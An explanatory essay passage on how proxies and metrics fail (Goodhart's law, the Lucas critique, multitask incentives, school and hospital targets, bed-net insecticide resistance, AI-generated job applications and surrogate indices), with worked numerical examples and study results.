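Sasieni is a paid adviser to GRAIL and the lead statistician of NHS-Galleri, a trial of GRAIL's blood test that uses advanced stage as its main outcome. These roles are a reason for caution about the paper's favourable view of the endpoint, but the statistical argument about missed effects doesn't depend on that view.

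NHS-Galleri enrolled about 142,000 people in England to see whether a yearly blood test for many cancers would reduce diagnoses at stages III and IV. *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the test made no difference to the two stages combined, so the trial missed its main outcome. Stage IV diagnoses alone fell by 14 per cent, but this was not statistically significant, according to *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). Adopting stage IV as the surrogate now because it gave the better result would risk regressional failure, because it would mean choosing the most favourable of several noisy measures. Sasieni and colleagues also warn that blood tests for tumour DNA probably find aggressive cancers more easily, in which case a fall in advanced cases would overstate lives saved.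 The researchers are still collecting data on deaths, but Levin-Scherz says the trial was too small to detect a difference in mortality.

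## What happens when the people being measured respond?

Teachers, clinicians and sales staff may well change what they do once someone starts measuring their work, whereas extra heartbeats do not become rarer because a doctor has started counting them. If people's response weakens the link between the measure and the goal, the result is an *adversarial failure*.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two routes to this failure. In the first, people already want something that depends on the measure, so they corrupt it. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of an American insurer that pays for counselling for panic disorder but not for generalised anxiety. A clinician may be tempted to record panic disorder for a patient who has generalised anxiety and can't otherwise afford care. This may well help the patient, but it makes the insurer's records less accurate.

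In the second route, the person in charge offers a reward, which gives people a reason to care about a measure they would otherwise have ignored. The usual example is a story about colonial Delhi in which the British paid a bounty for dead cobras. In the story, residents bred cobras to collect the bounty, then released them when the payments stopped. Writers tend to repeat it without citing any record from the time, so it is safer to treat it as a parable.

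### The rats of Hanoi

A similar episode in Hanoi is better documented, thanks largely to the historian Michael Vann. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* retells his account. In 1902, French officials who feared bubonic plague began paying rat catchers for each dead rat. Deliveries soared, but the number of rats underground did not seem to fall. The corpses became a nuisance, so the officials paid for tails instead and extended the offer to all residents, at one cent a tail.

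Residents soon noticed rats without tails running through the city. Perhaps catchers had cut off the tails and let the rats go so that they could breed. Some people farmed rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their rats and the population surged.

The goal was fewer rats, and the proxy was the number of tails. Switching from corpses to tails made the proxy worse, because a corpse at least proves that one rat is dead. For anyone who lived off the bounty, the proxy now conflicted with the goal, since a steady supply of tails required a steady supply of rats. The psychologist Bruce Burns argues in a commentary published with *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that tails might have worked reasonably well if residents had cared as much as the officials about getting rid of the rats.

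Gaming was probably not the only reason for the failure. José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, another commentator, points out that the sewers the French had built were an ideal home for rats in a tropical climate. The bounty might not have cleared the rats from them even if nobody had cheated.

### The Lucas critique

People can also upset a policy by planning sensibly around it, without trying to fool anyone. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that this undermined the main way economists forecast the effects of policy. They estimated how people had behaved in the past and assumed that people would behave the same way under a new policy, even though past behaviour was partly a response to the old one.

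One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machines. He used an interest rate of 14 per cent a year and assumed that machines wear out at 15 per cent a year. Suppose a machine costs £100. Having it for a year costs the firm the purchase price plus interest, minus what the machine is worth at the end. Without a credit, that is £114 − £85 = £29.

Now the government offers a 10 per cent credit, so a new machine costs the firm £90. What the machine will be worth in a year depends on whether the credit will still exist, because nobody pays full price for a used machine when new ones are 10 per cent cheaper. The yearly cost therefore depends on what firms expect:

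| What firms expect | Cost in a year without the credit | Cost in a year with the credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credit is very unlikely, but permanent once it comes | £29.00 | £26.10 | £2.90 |
| The credit lasts one year and has a one-in-five chance of returning in any later year | £30.70 | £17.60 | £13.10 |

A temporary credit gives firms a strong reason to buy now and, in years without it, a reason to wait, since anything they buy may lose value when the credit returns. If investment rises in proportion to the fall in cost, switching on the temporary credit raises investment about 4.5 times as much as introducing the permanent one. An economist who measured the response under one rule and used it to forecast the other would be wrong by that factor, however good the data. Lucas thought the true factor was probably somewhat smaller, because firms take time to adjust.

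His best-known example concerns inflation and output. A seller who sees the price of their own product rise can't tell whether it has become more valuable or whether all prices are rising. Only the first is a reason to produce more. In Lucas's model, with prices in logarithms:

output above normal = β × θ × (actual price level − expected price level)

θ = var(relative prices) / (var(relative prices) + var(general price level))

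β measures how willing sellers are to produce more when they think their own price has risen relative to others. θ is the share of a surprising price rise that they attribute to their own product. It has the same form as the fraction used earlier to mark down a noisy score, because the seller faces the same problem of separating a signal from noise.

Suppose the two variances are equal, so θ is 1/2. Data from this period will show that output rises when inflation does, but not how that relation changes under a new policy. If the government then tries to raise output with frequent bursts of inflation, and these raise the variance of the general price level ninefold, θ falls to 1/10. If it instead chooses a permanently higher rate of inflation, expected prices rise along with actual ones and output does not rise.

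### How the critique differs from Goodhart's law

Lucas's argument applies even without a proxy. In the tax example, the government could want more investment and measure investment perfectly, and its forecast would still be wrong. Goodhart's law, in its broad modern sense, also covers failures in which nobody changes their plans, such as choosing an option that scored highest by luck. The two overlap when someone adopts a policy because of a statistical relation and people's responses to the policy change that relation.

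Lucas also explained more than Goodhart did. He identified one cause of the breakdown and said that a forecaster would need to know how people's behaviour depends on the policy rule. He thought forecasters could learn this for rules that people understand and expect to last, but not for a series of unannounced decisions. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

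The idea behind the Lucas critique is older than both Lucas's essay and Goodhart's observation, which Manheim calls a precursor to the critique. Lucas wrote that almost everything in his essay was already implicit in earlier work, and *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) traces its central point back to the econometrician Ragnar Frisch. According to the same paper, many of the model-builders under attack doubted that changes in policy rules explained why unemployment and inflation had risen together in the 1970s, and some tried to test that explanation. Their doubts were about how much the critique mattered in that case, which is a separate question from whether it is valid in principle.

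### When a job has several parts

An incentive can do harm even if everyone is honest and understands the rules. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Tying pay closely to the measured tasks can draw effort away from the others, so weak incentives, or none, may be best.

A small model in the same spirit shows when this happens. A teacher spends x hours a week preparing lessons on skills that a test covers and y hours on skills that it doesn't. The teacher chooses x and y to make this as large as possible:

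(m + b)x + my − ½x² − ½y² − sxy

Here m is how much the teacher cares about the work for its own sake, and b is the bonus for each hour's worth of results on the test. The squared terms make each extra hour more tiring than the last. The number s measures how much an hour on one task adds to the burden of an hour on the other.

Let m be 7.5 and s be 0.5. The last two columns show the value to pupils under different assumptions about what an hour of each kind is worth:

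| Bonus | Tested hours | Untested hours | Value if tested hours are worth 4 and untested 2 | Value if tested hours are worth 2 and untested 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 4 | 36 | 38 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 42 | 36 |

Test results improve by the same amount in both cases, so the school can't tell from them which case it is in. The teacher's total working hours also rise from 10 to 12, which an inspector might take as a further sign of success.

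After allowing for the teacher's extra effort, the best bonus is the value of a tested hour minus s times the value of an untested hour. That is 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3 in the first case. In the second, it is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so the school should pay no bonus at all. If s were zero, the untested work would not suffer and the school could ignore it when setting the bonus. If s were negative, work on one task would make the other easier, and the bonus would improve both. (Test results also depend on luck, and teachers who dislike risk would need extra pay to accept it. That is another reason for a smaller bonus.)

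Holmström and Milgrom also concluded that an employer can assign easily measured tasks to some workers and hard-to-measure tasks to others. The employer can then give the first group strong incentives without drawing effort away from the hard-to-measure tasks.

The model assumes that people can earn more only by doing more of the measured task, but there are often easier ways. In another commentary in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, Mihnea Moldoveanu, who studies management, describes a salesperson who earns 10 per cent on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter, 15 per cent on the next million and 20 per cent on anything above that. Sales of $4 million spread evenly over the year earn $400,000 in commission. Closing every deal in the same quarter earns $650,000. The company pays $250,000 more for the same sales and gets a less steady income. A flat commission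 would remove this opportunity, but Moldoveanu expects the salesperson to find others, because companies hire experts who know more about the work than their managers do.

### Schools and hospitals

To find out how much of an improvement is real, researchers need a second measure that nobody had a reason to raise. In the 1990s, Chicago began using a standardised test to decide which pupils had to repeat a year and which schools went on probation. Pupils also took a state test with much lower stakes, which the economist Brian Jacob could use as the second measure.

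Scores on the high-stakes test rose sharply relative to both earlier trends and other Midwestern cities, but younger pupils made no matching gain on the low-stakes test. Jacob also found that schools put more pupils into special education and shifted attention away from science and social studies, as the model would predict. Pupils may not try as hard on a test that doesn't count, so some may have learned more than their low-stakes scores showed. Still, the rise on the high-stakes test alone would have given much too favourable a picture.

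The evidence from English hospitals is more encouraging. In the early 2000s the government set maximum waiting times, published each hospital's record and threatened managers' jobs. Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which didn't adopt the same regime. They found that the targets reduced waiting times, with no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely watched work or sent patients home in worse health.

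Some hospitals also gamed the measurements. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described emergency departments that left patients in ambulances outside until staff were ready to start timing their wait, and hospitals that brought in extra staff for the week they knew officials would be measuring. These findings don't contradict Propper's, because hospitals can exaggerate an improvement that is partly real.

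The difference probably arises because a shorter wait is itself part of what patients want, whereas a test score is only a sign of what pupils have learned. A hospital that shortens waits has therefore achieved something even if it also manipulates its figures, while a school that drills pupils in the format of one test may have achieved very little. Targets are most likely to help when the measure covers a large part of the goal, when faking a result is harder than producing it, and when there is plenty of room to improve with little harm to other work. Long waits in England probably left such room.

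### One mechanism?

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, by John, Caldwell and colleagues, argues that what happened in Hanoi also happens in brains and in evolution. The paper calls anything that pursues a goal by means of feedback a "regulator", and anything the feedback acts on an "agent". It argues that a proxy comes under pressure to diverge from its goal when the regulator rewards or selects agents by the proxy and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that don't equally serve the goal. Agents needn't understand any of this, because trial and error or natural selection will sooner or later find the easiest way to raise the proxy.

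In the brain, the proxy is the signal carried by dopamine, a chemical that helps mark which actions are worth repeating. The agents are patterns of neural activity that compete for attention and energy. An addictive drug raises the signal directly, so the brain strengthens the patterns that lead to taking the drug, whatever this does to the person's health. Peahens choose mates by their tails, and the authors suggest that tails can evolve to be more extravagant without indicating healthier offspring.

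John and colleagues claim that this pressure exists, but not that it always prevails. A company whose internal targets reward useless products will eventually go out of business, which gives managers a reason to fix the targets. Some signals can't be faked because they are physically tied to what they indicate. Others stay informative even when inflated. For example, if every school raises its grades by the same amount, the best pupils still have the highest grades.

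In his commentary, the biologist Peter Nonacs objects that a peahen's evolutionary goal is to have as many grandchildren as possible, not to have the healthiest sons. If other peahens prefer large tails, a son with a large tail will father more offspring, so tail size is still an accurate proxy for a female choosing a mate.

This objection applies to more than peacocks. The officials in Hanoi could say what they wanted, so whether rat tails had failed as a proxy was a matter of fact. Evolution has no stated goal, so whether a proxy has failed depends on which goal the biologist assigns. This weakens the claim that the same mechanism operates everywhere, but it leaves the account of human institutions largely intact.

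Causal and adversarial failure need different remedies, even if the mechanism is the same. John and colleagues regard the two as functionally equivalent because they differ only in what makes the proxy rise. But a person can foresee an inspection and decide not to cheat, which a pattern of neural activity or a thermometer in cold water can't do.

### When the measure becomes the aim

People who game a target usually still know that it differs from the goal. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a further change, which he calls "value capture", in which people with rich, subtle values adopt a simple, usually numerical, version of them as their own aim. For example, someone buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up caring about the step count. No one has been deceived, and the person may be pleased with the result.

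Manheim describes research on "strategy surrogation" in companies, in which managers forget that a measure is an imperfect stand-in for their strategy and treat the two as the same. This can be harder to correct than cheating. An auditor can catch a salesperson who moves deals between quarters, but managers who have forgotten the goal aren't hiding anything, and they may be the people who were supposed to notice when the measure stopped working.

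### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to check how people achieve their results. A company that pays for sales can also track whether customers come back, since pushy selling tends to drive them away. In Hanoi, inspectors could have looked for rat farms. Manheim also recommends asking people, before a measure comes into use, to imagine how they would cheat it.

But checks take time and money, and the checkers usually know less than the people they check. Moldoveanu suggests hiring former practitioners who know the tricks. In the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), Oliver Braganza, one of John's co-authors, recalls his father's dismay at the shift in his hospital's staff from medical workers toward administrators. Each new control left less time for treating patients.

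Another option is to hide or vary the measure. Suppose a course has ten topics and the examination covers only one. Pupils who know which topic it will be have no reason to study the other nine, but they have a reason to study all ten if the examiner picks the topic at random and keeps it secret. A pupil's mark then depends partly on whether their best topic came up, so this remedy for adversarial failure adds to the noise that causes regressional failure. A longer examination would reduce the noise but cost more.

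Measures are also hard to keep secret. People can often work out what an employer is measuring by seeing who gets rewarded, and managers whose own results depend on the measure have a motive to reveal it. Manheim therefore thinks secrecy works best for measures that are used once and then replaced, such as exam papers. Choosing the measure after the work is finished makes gaming harder still, but it delays feedback and lets whoever chooses the measure show favouritism.

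Secrecy also conflicts with Lucas's advice. A government that hides its rule makes it harder for people to exploit the rule but also harder to forecast what they will do. Which effect matters more depends on the policy. Firms need to know about a tax credit because it works by changing their plans, while a surprise inspection is useful mainly because nobody knows the date in advance.

Using several measures makes it harder to do well by neglecting everything else. Braganza thinks this almost always helps, but he warns of a "proxy treadmill", in which each new measure reveals another neglected part of the goal, so another measure is needed. Heather Browning and Walter Veit, philosophers who work on animal welfare, are more hopeful. They argue in their commentary that a few well-chosen measures of different aspects of welfare could be enough. But more measures don't help if people can cheat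 on all of them in the same way, as a school could by leaking every test.

The remaining option is to lower the stakes attached to the measure. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) simulates agents who compete on a proxy and differ in how much their way of working serves the goal. Fiercer competition widened the gap between proxy and goal. It discouraged the agents who cared most about the goal and replaced those who fell behind with imitators of more proxy-minded ones. The speed of this drift was proportional to the intensity of competition. A simulation can't be used to estimate how large the effect is in a real profession, but it points to a harm that a study of existing staff would miss, because the people who leave are the ones who cared most about the goal.

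One way to lower the stakes is to reward people for reaching a standard but not for exceeding it, though this has its own problems. Airlines have to limit how many hours their crews work, and Manheim reports an argument that they treated the limit as a target and scheduled crews as close to it as possible.

Another option is to use the measure only for diagnosis, for example to find out which staff need help and who could mentor them. But it can be hard to limit a measure to that use. England's phonics check, a reading test for pupils in their first year of formal schooling, is useful for finding children who may struggle to read, but according to Manheim, it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools.

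Weak incentives also rely on people wanting to do the job. In the second case of the teaching model, a bonus of 3 lowered the value to pupils from 40 to 36. Suppose now that the teacher doesn't care about the work at all (m = 0). Without a bonus, the teacher prepares nothing and the value is zero. With the bonus, the teacher spends three hours on tested skills and none on the rest, for a value of 6, so the bonus now helps the pupils. To set the bonus well, a school therefore has to know how much its teachers care about the work, and it can't learn that from test scores.

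## How do proxies fail when the world changes for other reasons?

A proxy can stop working because an outside change has altered its relation to the goal, even if nobody has pushed the proxy too far or gamed it. The banking reform that disrupted the Bank of England's M3 equations was largely a change of this kind.

A change in the proxy's own values is much easier to deal with. Suppose a health department wants children to be free of malaria, and its proxy is the share of children who sleep under bed nets. In past surveys that share was 60 per cent. Of the children under nets, 80 per cent were free of malaria, compared with 50 per cent of the others, which makes 68 per cent overall. (Assume for now that a net protects only the child who sleeps under it.) Here are two ways in which conditions might change:

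| Change | Free of malaria: forecast from past surveys | Free of malaria: actual |
|---|---|---|
| Net use falls to 30%, and nets protect as well as before | 59% | 59% |
| Net use stays at 60%, but only 60% of children under nets are now free of malaria | 68% | 56% |

When net use falls, the department can reweight its old figures. With 30 per cent of children at the 80 per cent rate and 70 per cent at the 50 per cent rate, the overall rate is 59 per cent. Reweighting doesn't help when the nets themselves protect less, because the old surveys don't show how well nets work under the new conditions. The department would have to test children for malaria again, but it may not realise this because net use, the only figure it watches, hasn't changed.

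Statisticians call a change in the proxy's values "covariate shift" and a change in its relation to the goal "concept drift". Only concept drift can be an outside change in the sense used here. Reweighting works only if the new values lie within the range of the old data, and only if whatever moved the proxy didn't also affect the goal directly. If families stopped using nets because a drought had killed most of the mosquitoes, far more than 50 per cent of the children without nets would be free of malaria.

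### Is this Goodhart's law?

Goodhart wrote about regularities that collapse under pressure "for control purposes", so on a strict reading his law doesn't cover changes that have other causes. Manheim and Garrabrant take this strict view. Neth in effect does too, defining proxy failure as a fall in the goal that occurs as someone maximises the proxy.

Read broadly, the law covers any use of a proxy outside the conditions in which people checked it. Manheim comes closer to this view when writing alone. He lists three ways metrics fail: they fit the goal badly, they encourage cheating, or people keep using them after underlying changes have made them irrelevant. He also says Goodhart's original observation was about what happens to inference when the rules change, which fits the history of M3 rather well.

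*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* favours a definition that falls between the two. It covers only failures beyond a measure's ordinary imprecision, and it requires that someone be trying to optimise, though the attempt needn't have broken the relation. A department that hands out nets and prevents less malaria than it expected would qualify, whatever the reason.

The choice of definition matters because the remedies differ. If pressure on a proxy causes a failure, easing the pressure generally reduces the failure. In the earlier example where G = M − 0.05M², cutting M from 20 to 10 raises the goal from 0 to 5. Suppose instead that each unit of M used to add 1 to the goal, but an outside change has reduced this to 0.2. At M = 10 the goal has dropped from 10 to 2, and halving M would reduce it further, to 1. Someone who treats every failing proxy as over-optimised will cut back on things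 that still do some good.

The strict definition is therefore better for deciding what to do about a failure, but the wide one is a better warning, since anyone who relies on a proxy needs to worry about both kinds of failure. The two kinds also overlap in practice, because pressure can push a system into a new regime and an outside change can give people a new way to game a measure.

### Why easy measures are more exposed

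People often choose a proxy because it is quick and cheap to measure. Manheim thinks cost is one reason why they settle for easy measures over ones that represent the goal well. One of his examples is fat intake, which is easy to understand and for which data are readily available. But the type of fat matters. Trans fats are harmful, while polyunsaturated fats seem to be good for people. If food manufacturers replaced one with the other, a country's fat intake could stay the same while its health improved. (An outside change can be good news, but the proxy still misses it.)

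Quick measures tend to sit close to the intervention, with several causal steps left before the outcome. A programme that distributes nets to prevent deaths from malaria depends on four:

1. Families who receive nets sleep under them.
2. The nets block or kill mosquitoes.
3. People therefore catch malaria less often.
4. Fewer of them die.

The programme can count the nets it has delivered within days, but the count is a good guide to deaths only if all four steps hold. A survey of infections takes longer, but it is a good guide to deaths if just the last step holds.

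Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps has a 0.95 chance of holding through any given year, independently of the other steps and of earlier years. The chance that a single step holds for five years is 0.95⁵, or 0.77, and the chance that all four do is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. The four-step chain therefore has an obsolescence rate (the yearly probability that an intervention stops having its effect because conditions have changed) of about 19 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single step.

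Exposure here depends only on the number of steps multiplied by the number of years, so one step that has to hold for twenty years is as exposed as four steps that have to hold for five. This is a problem for education. Manheim points out that many of its aims, such as fitness for the future job market, lie far beyond the period in which anyone can measure results. A school might have only one step between its exam results and its pupils' later careers, but that step has to hold through a couple of decades of economic change.

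The independence assumption makes a large difference. A war or an epidemic might stop families using nets, interrupt treatment and close clinics all at once. If the four steps always failed together, the chain would have a 0.77 chance of lasting five years, the same as a single step. That is the upper limit, because a chain can't be more reliable than its weakest step. If no two steps ever failed in the same five years, the chance would be only 0.10. Shared shocks are common, so for a given reliability of each step, the true figure is probably above the 0.36 that independence implies. But when a chain exposed to shared shocks breaks, several steps may need repair at once.

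The assumption that every step is equally fragile matters less. If half of all steps were permanent and the other half had a 10 per cent chance of failing each year, the probability that every step still held after five years would be 0.80 with one step and 0.40 with four.

Real steps also weaken more often than they fail completely. But if each of the four steps keeps 95 per cent of its strength from one year to the next, and their effects multiply, the programme has 36 per cent of its original effect after five years, so the calculation gives the same result.

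Measures close to the outcome are not always better. Deaths are rare, so counting them gives noisy results, and a study that takes five years to finish describes the conditions of five years ago.

### Bed nets and resistant mosquitoes

Health programmes have distributed insecticide-treated nets across Africa for about two decades, and the nets have prevented a great deal of malaria. Until 2017 the World Health Organization recommended only one class of insecticide for them, pyrethroids, which many mosquitoes can now survive. A programme that only counts nets delivered would not detect this resistance.

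A large trial in the Misungwi district of Tanzania compared standard pyrethroid nets with three newer types that each add a second chemical. Piperonyl butoxide blocks the enzymes that resistant mosquitoes use to break down pyrethroids, pyriproxyfen sterilises mosquitoes, and chlorfenapyr kills them by disrupting their energy supply. In January 2019 the researchers handed out 147,230 nets, one for every two people, in 84 groups of villages or hamlets, each randomly assigned one of the four net types. The table gives the main results from Mosha, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness against malaria*, with malaria measured as the share of children who tested positive.

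| Net | Price | People using a trial net after 2 years | Malaria before | Malaria after 1 year | Malaria after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrethroid only | $2.07 | 49.5% | 45.9% | 31.2% | 45.8% |
| With pyriproxyfen | $3.68 | 38.3% | 46.2% | 21.7% | 37.5% |
| With piperonyl butoxide | $2.98 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 19.2% | 40.7% |
| With chlorfenapyr | $3.02 | 46.4% | 42.7% | 15.6% | 25.6% |

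The proxy, the rate at which households were offered nets, was the same in all four groups. Yet after two years, children in the chlorfenapyr villages had far less malaria than those in the standard villages (odds ratio 0.45, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.67). Net use was similar in these two groups, so it can't explain the difference.

A donor who tried to maximise nets per dollar would have chosen standard nets, which were the worse choice. Counting only the purchase price, $1,000 bought 483 standard nets or 331 nets with chlorfenapyr. But Mosha and colleagues estimate that the more expensive nets cost the public sector only about $19 for each extra year of healthy life, with an uncertainty range of $1 to $105.

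The trial compared insecticides over the same period, so it doesn't directly show that standard nets used to work better. Comparing malaria before and after wouldn't settle this either, because many people already had nets at the start and malaria varies with the season and from year to year. In the villages with standard nets, the rate was almost the same two years later. Laboratory tests provide part of the evidence for resistance. Even ten times the usual test dose of pyrethroid killed fewer than 85 per cent of *Anopheles funestus*, the main local mosquito species. The researchers found no resistance to chlorfenapyr.

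Piperonyl butoxide provides a more direct test, because it is meant to restore the pyrethroid's killing power. If resistance were not a problem, adding it should make little difference. In two earlier trials in areas with resistance, nets with piperonyl butoxide reduced malaria by 44 per cent in Tanzania and 27 per cent in Uganda, compared with nets without it. In Misungwi, adding it roughly halved malaria cases in the first year, but the advantage had gone by the second.

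That loss in the second year seems to have come from other steps in the chain. Fewer than a third of people were still sleeping under the piperonyl butoxide nets, and 43 per cent of those that researchers examined were badly torn, compared with 28 per cent of the standard nets. Low use doesn't fully explain the loss, because even children who slept under the piperonyl butoxide nets had almost as much malaria as children under standard nets (39.0 against 43.9 per cent). By then the piperonyl butoxide nets had also lost about 70 per cent of that chemical. A count of nets delivered would not have shown any of these problems.

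Resistance weakened the link between standard nets and malaria without destroying it. Lukole, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Community benefits of mass distribution*, compared children in the same trial who had slept under any net the night before with children who hadn't:

| Malaria after 2 years | Children under a net | Children without one |
|---|---|---|
| Standard villages | 42.5% | 61.7% |
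| Chlorfenapyr villages | 20.9% | 43.2% |

A child without a net in a chlorfenapyr village was about as likely to have malaria as a child with a net in a standard village. This is probably because nets protect people in two ways. The fabric keeps mosquitoes off the person inside, and the insecticide kills mosquitoes that would have bitten someone else. Resistance removes much of the second benefit but leaves the first. Among children without nets, the difference between the two groups of villages was not quite statistically significant after two years, but it was significant at the next two surveys.

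This makes the damage hard to spot with an ordinary check. Within the standard villages, children under nets still had clearly less malaria than the others, so a researcher who looked only there would conclude that nets were working. That comparison can't detect the lost protection for neighbours, because both groups of children have lost it. (It is also why reweighting in the first example would be too optimistic in practice. When fewer people use effective nets, the children without them become less safe too.)

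The new nets may not keep working everywhere. *Differential impact of dual-active ingredient long-lasting insecticidal nets on primary malaria vectors* reports that chlorfenapyr nets cut the density of *Anopheles funestus* by 74 per cent over three years compared with standard nets, but that the newer nets had less effect on another species, *Anopheles arabiensis*. If *arabiensis* became more common, each net might prevent less malaria even if no mosquitoes had become more resistant to insecticide.

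Resistance is almost entirely an outside change for a charity that pays for nets in one more district, but it is partly the doing of donors and governments as a whole. Insecticide kills the vulnerable mosquitoes and leaves the resistant ones to breed, so mass distribution of nets helped to cause resistance, as did farmers who sprayed similar chemicals on crops. Distributing fewer pyrethroid nets might have slowed its spread, but distributing fewer now would not restore the protection people have already lost. Mosha and colleagues want plans for managing resistance in place before chlorfenapyr nets go into wide use, since mosquitoes could become resistant to chlorfenapyr too.

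### When writing becomes cheap

A well-written document used to be evidence that someone had spent time on it. Generative AI has weakened that evidence by making such text quick to produce, though the technology was developed for reasons that had little to do with the people who relied on the evidence.

arXiv is an online archive where scientists post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Growth therefore rose from about 10 per cent a year to about 40 per cent. The archive's volunteer moderators had relied on a practical limit to how fast anyone could write independent papers, and they stepped in when a submitter went well above it. With AI tools that limit is no longer clear. From 1 October 2026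 arXiv has allowed each submitter only two new papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap while the archive works out better rules.

We can't tell from the figures whether the relation between papers and research has changed. The number of papers would double if AI let scientists do twice as much good work, but also if it let them write twice as many papers about the same amount of work. Only in the second case would each paper represent less research than before. Both are probably happening to some extent. To separate them, someone would have to judge the quality of a sample of papers from before and after scientists started using AI.

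Avasthi (2026), a scientist who objects to the cap, stresses the first possibility. She argues that researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days, and that the cap ties the flow of science to the time volunteers have. This is a fair criticism of the cap as a measure of how much research people can do. The cap makes more sense as a way to protect moderators, who along with staff had to deal with almost 9,000 support requests in September. But it can't restore the old signal, because it only limits how many papers a person submits, and each of those papers may still have taken an afternoon.

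Job applications provide better evidence, because researchers can check how the hired worker performed. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 small coding jobs on the website Freelancer.com and the 2.7 million applications for them. They had a language model score most of the applications from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely they were tailored to the job. The site's records also showed how long each applicant had spent between opening the advertisement and applying, which served as a measure of effort. The table compares the period before the release of ChatGPT with one well after it:

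| | January 2021 to November 2022 | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut that would win over employers as much as one standard deviation of score | $26 | $15 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result for each point of score | 1.7 percentage points | 0 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result for each doubling of time spent | 3.5 percentage points | 3.2 percentage points |

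Before ChatGPT, a tailored application was a useful signal even though the average applicant spent only a minute and a half on it. Galdin and Silbert explain this with a theory from the economist Michael Spence. A signal is informative if sending it takes good workers less effort than bad ones, so that only good workers think it worth the trouble. When software writes the application, it takes almost no effort for anyone, so good workers lose that advantage.

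The ranking of applications by score was no longer informative, so employers couldn't have solved the problem by raising their standards, as they could have if every score had risen by the same amount. The scores were more spread out than before, so the applications hadn't become too alike to tell apart. The 2024 estimate comes from only 1,659 hired workers, but it is precise enough to rule out anything close to the old effect.

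Workers who spent longer on an application still did better work, by almost as much as before, but the extra time no longer reliably produced a better application. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower on average, even among applications by the same worker.

Galdin and Silbert could observe results only for people who got the job, which can distort such comparisons. An employer who hires someone despite a poor application has probably seen some other strength, so applications look less informative than they are. But employers paid less attention to the score in 2024, which should have reduced this distortion, so it is unlikely to explain why the relation vanished.

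How much harm this did is less clear. In a simulation of the same market without written signals, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. The simulation relied on a model fitted to the earlier period, and nobody has observed such a shift. Simulated employers gained very slightly, because they paid lower wages. In the real data, the share of jobs completed was only 1 per cent lower than before, although AI may also have helped people to do the jobs.

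*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a study of cover letters on Freelancer, also found that the letters became less informative, but found no evidence that overall wages or how often jobs were filled changed. The two studies are compatible, because the total number of hires can stay the same while different people get hired. *Signaling in the Age of AI* adds that the damage could be greater in markets where employers have fewer other credible signals.

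The arrival of AI was an outside change, but it made tailored applications less informative because applicants used it to look good, as in adversarial failure. Easing the pressure to look good would not help much. If employers stopped rewarding tailored applications, fewer people would use AI to fake them, but good workers would have no reason to write them either. The website could instead show employers how long each applicant spent on the application, since that still predicts good work, but applicants would probably soon learn to inflate that time by leaving the page open.

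## How can one tell whether a proxy will hold in new conditions?

Old data are a guide to new conditions only if something has stayed the same. When the health department reweighted its bed-net survey, for example, it assumed that a net still protected each child as well as before. Every other method also requires some relation to stay the same, and the methods differ mainly in which one. In general, people who want to assume less have to collect more new data or accept a vaguer answer.

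### Forecasting from several short-term measures

A government may have to decide whether to continue a job-training programme years before anyone can see its full effect on people's careers. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into a forecast of the long-term outcome. They need data on two groups of people. For one group, in an experiment, they know who received the treatment and how those people were doing soon afterwards. For the other, which may come from older records, they know the short-term measures and the long-term outcome, but not who was treated. The method then has three steps:

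1. In the records, estimate how the long-term outcome depends on the short-term measures and on background characteristics such as age.
2. Use this relation to predict the long-term outcome of everyone in the experiment. The prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average prediction for untreated people from the average for treated people.

Suppose an experiment finds that smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the records, each extra point in maths goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 1 percentage point higher chance. If these relations are linear, the estimated effect on finishing school is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

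Besides a fair experiment, the method needs two assumptions:

- Surrogacy: among people in the experiment with the same short-term measures and background, knowing who was treated doesn't help to predict the long-term outcome. This is Prentice's first condition, applied to a set of measures.
- Comparability: people with the same short-term measures and background have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in the records as in the experiment.

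Outside change mainly threatens the comparability assumption, because the records often describe an earlier period. Researchers rarely state this assumption. Athey and colleagues prove that researchers can never disprove comparability or surrogacy from the two datasets alone, because nobody in either dataset has both a known treatment and a known long-term outcome.

Using several measures makes surrogacy more plausible. Suppose the records cover informative advertisements, and people who clicked on them often bought the product. A misleading advertisement might get more clicks without increasing sales, so a sales forecast based only on clicks would be too high. Also using the time people spent on the seller's website should reduce the error.

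### A test on job training

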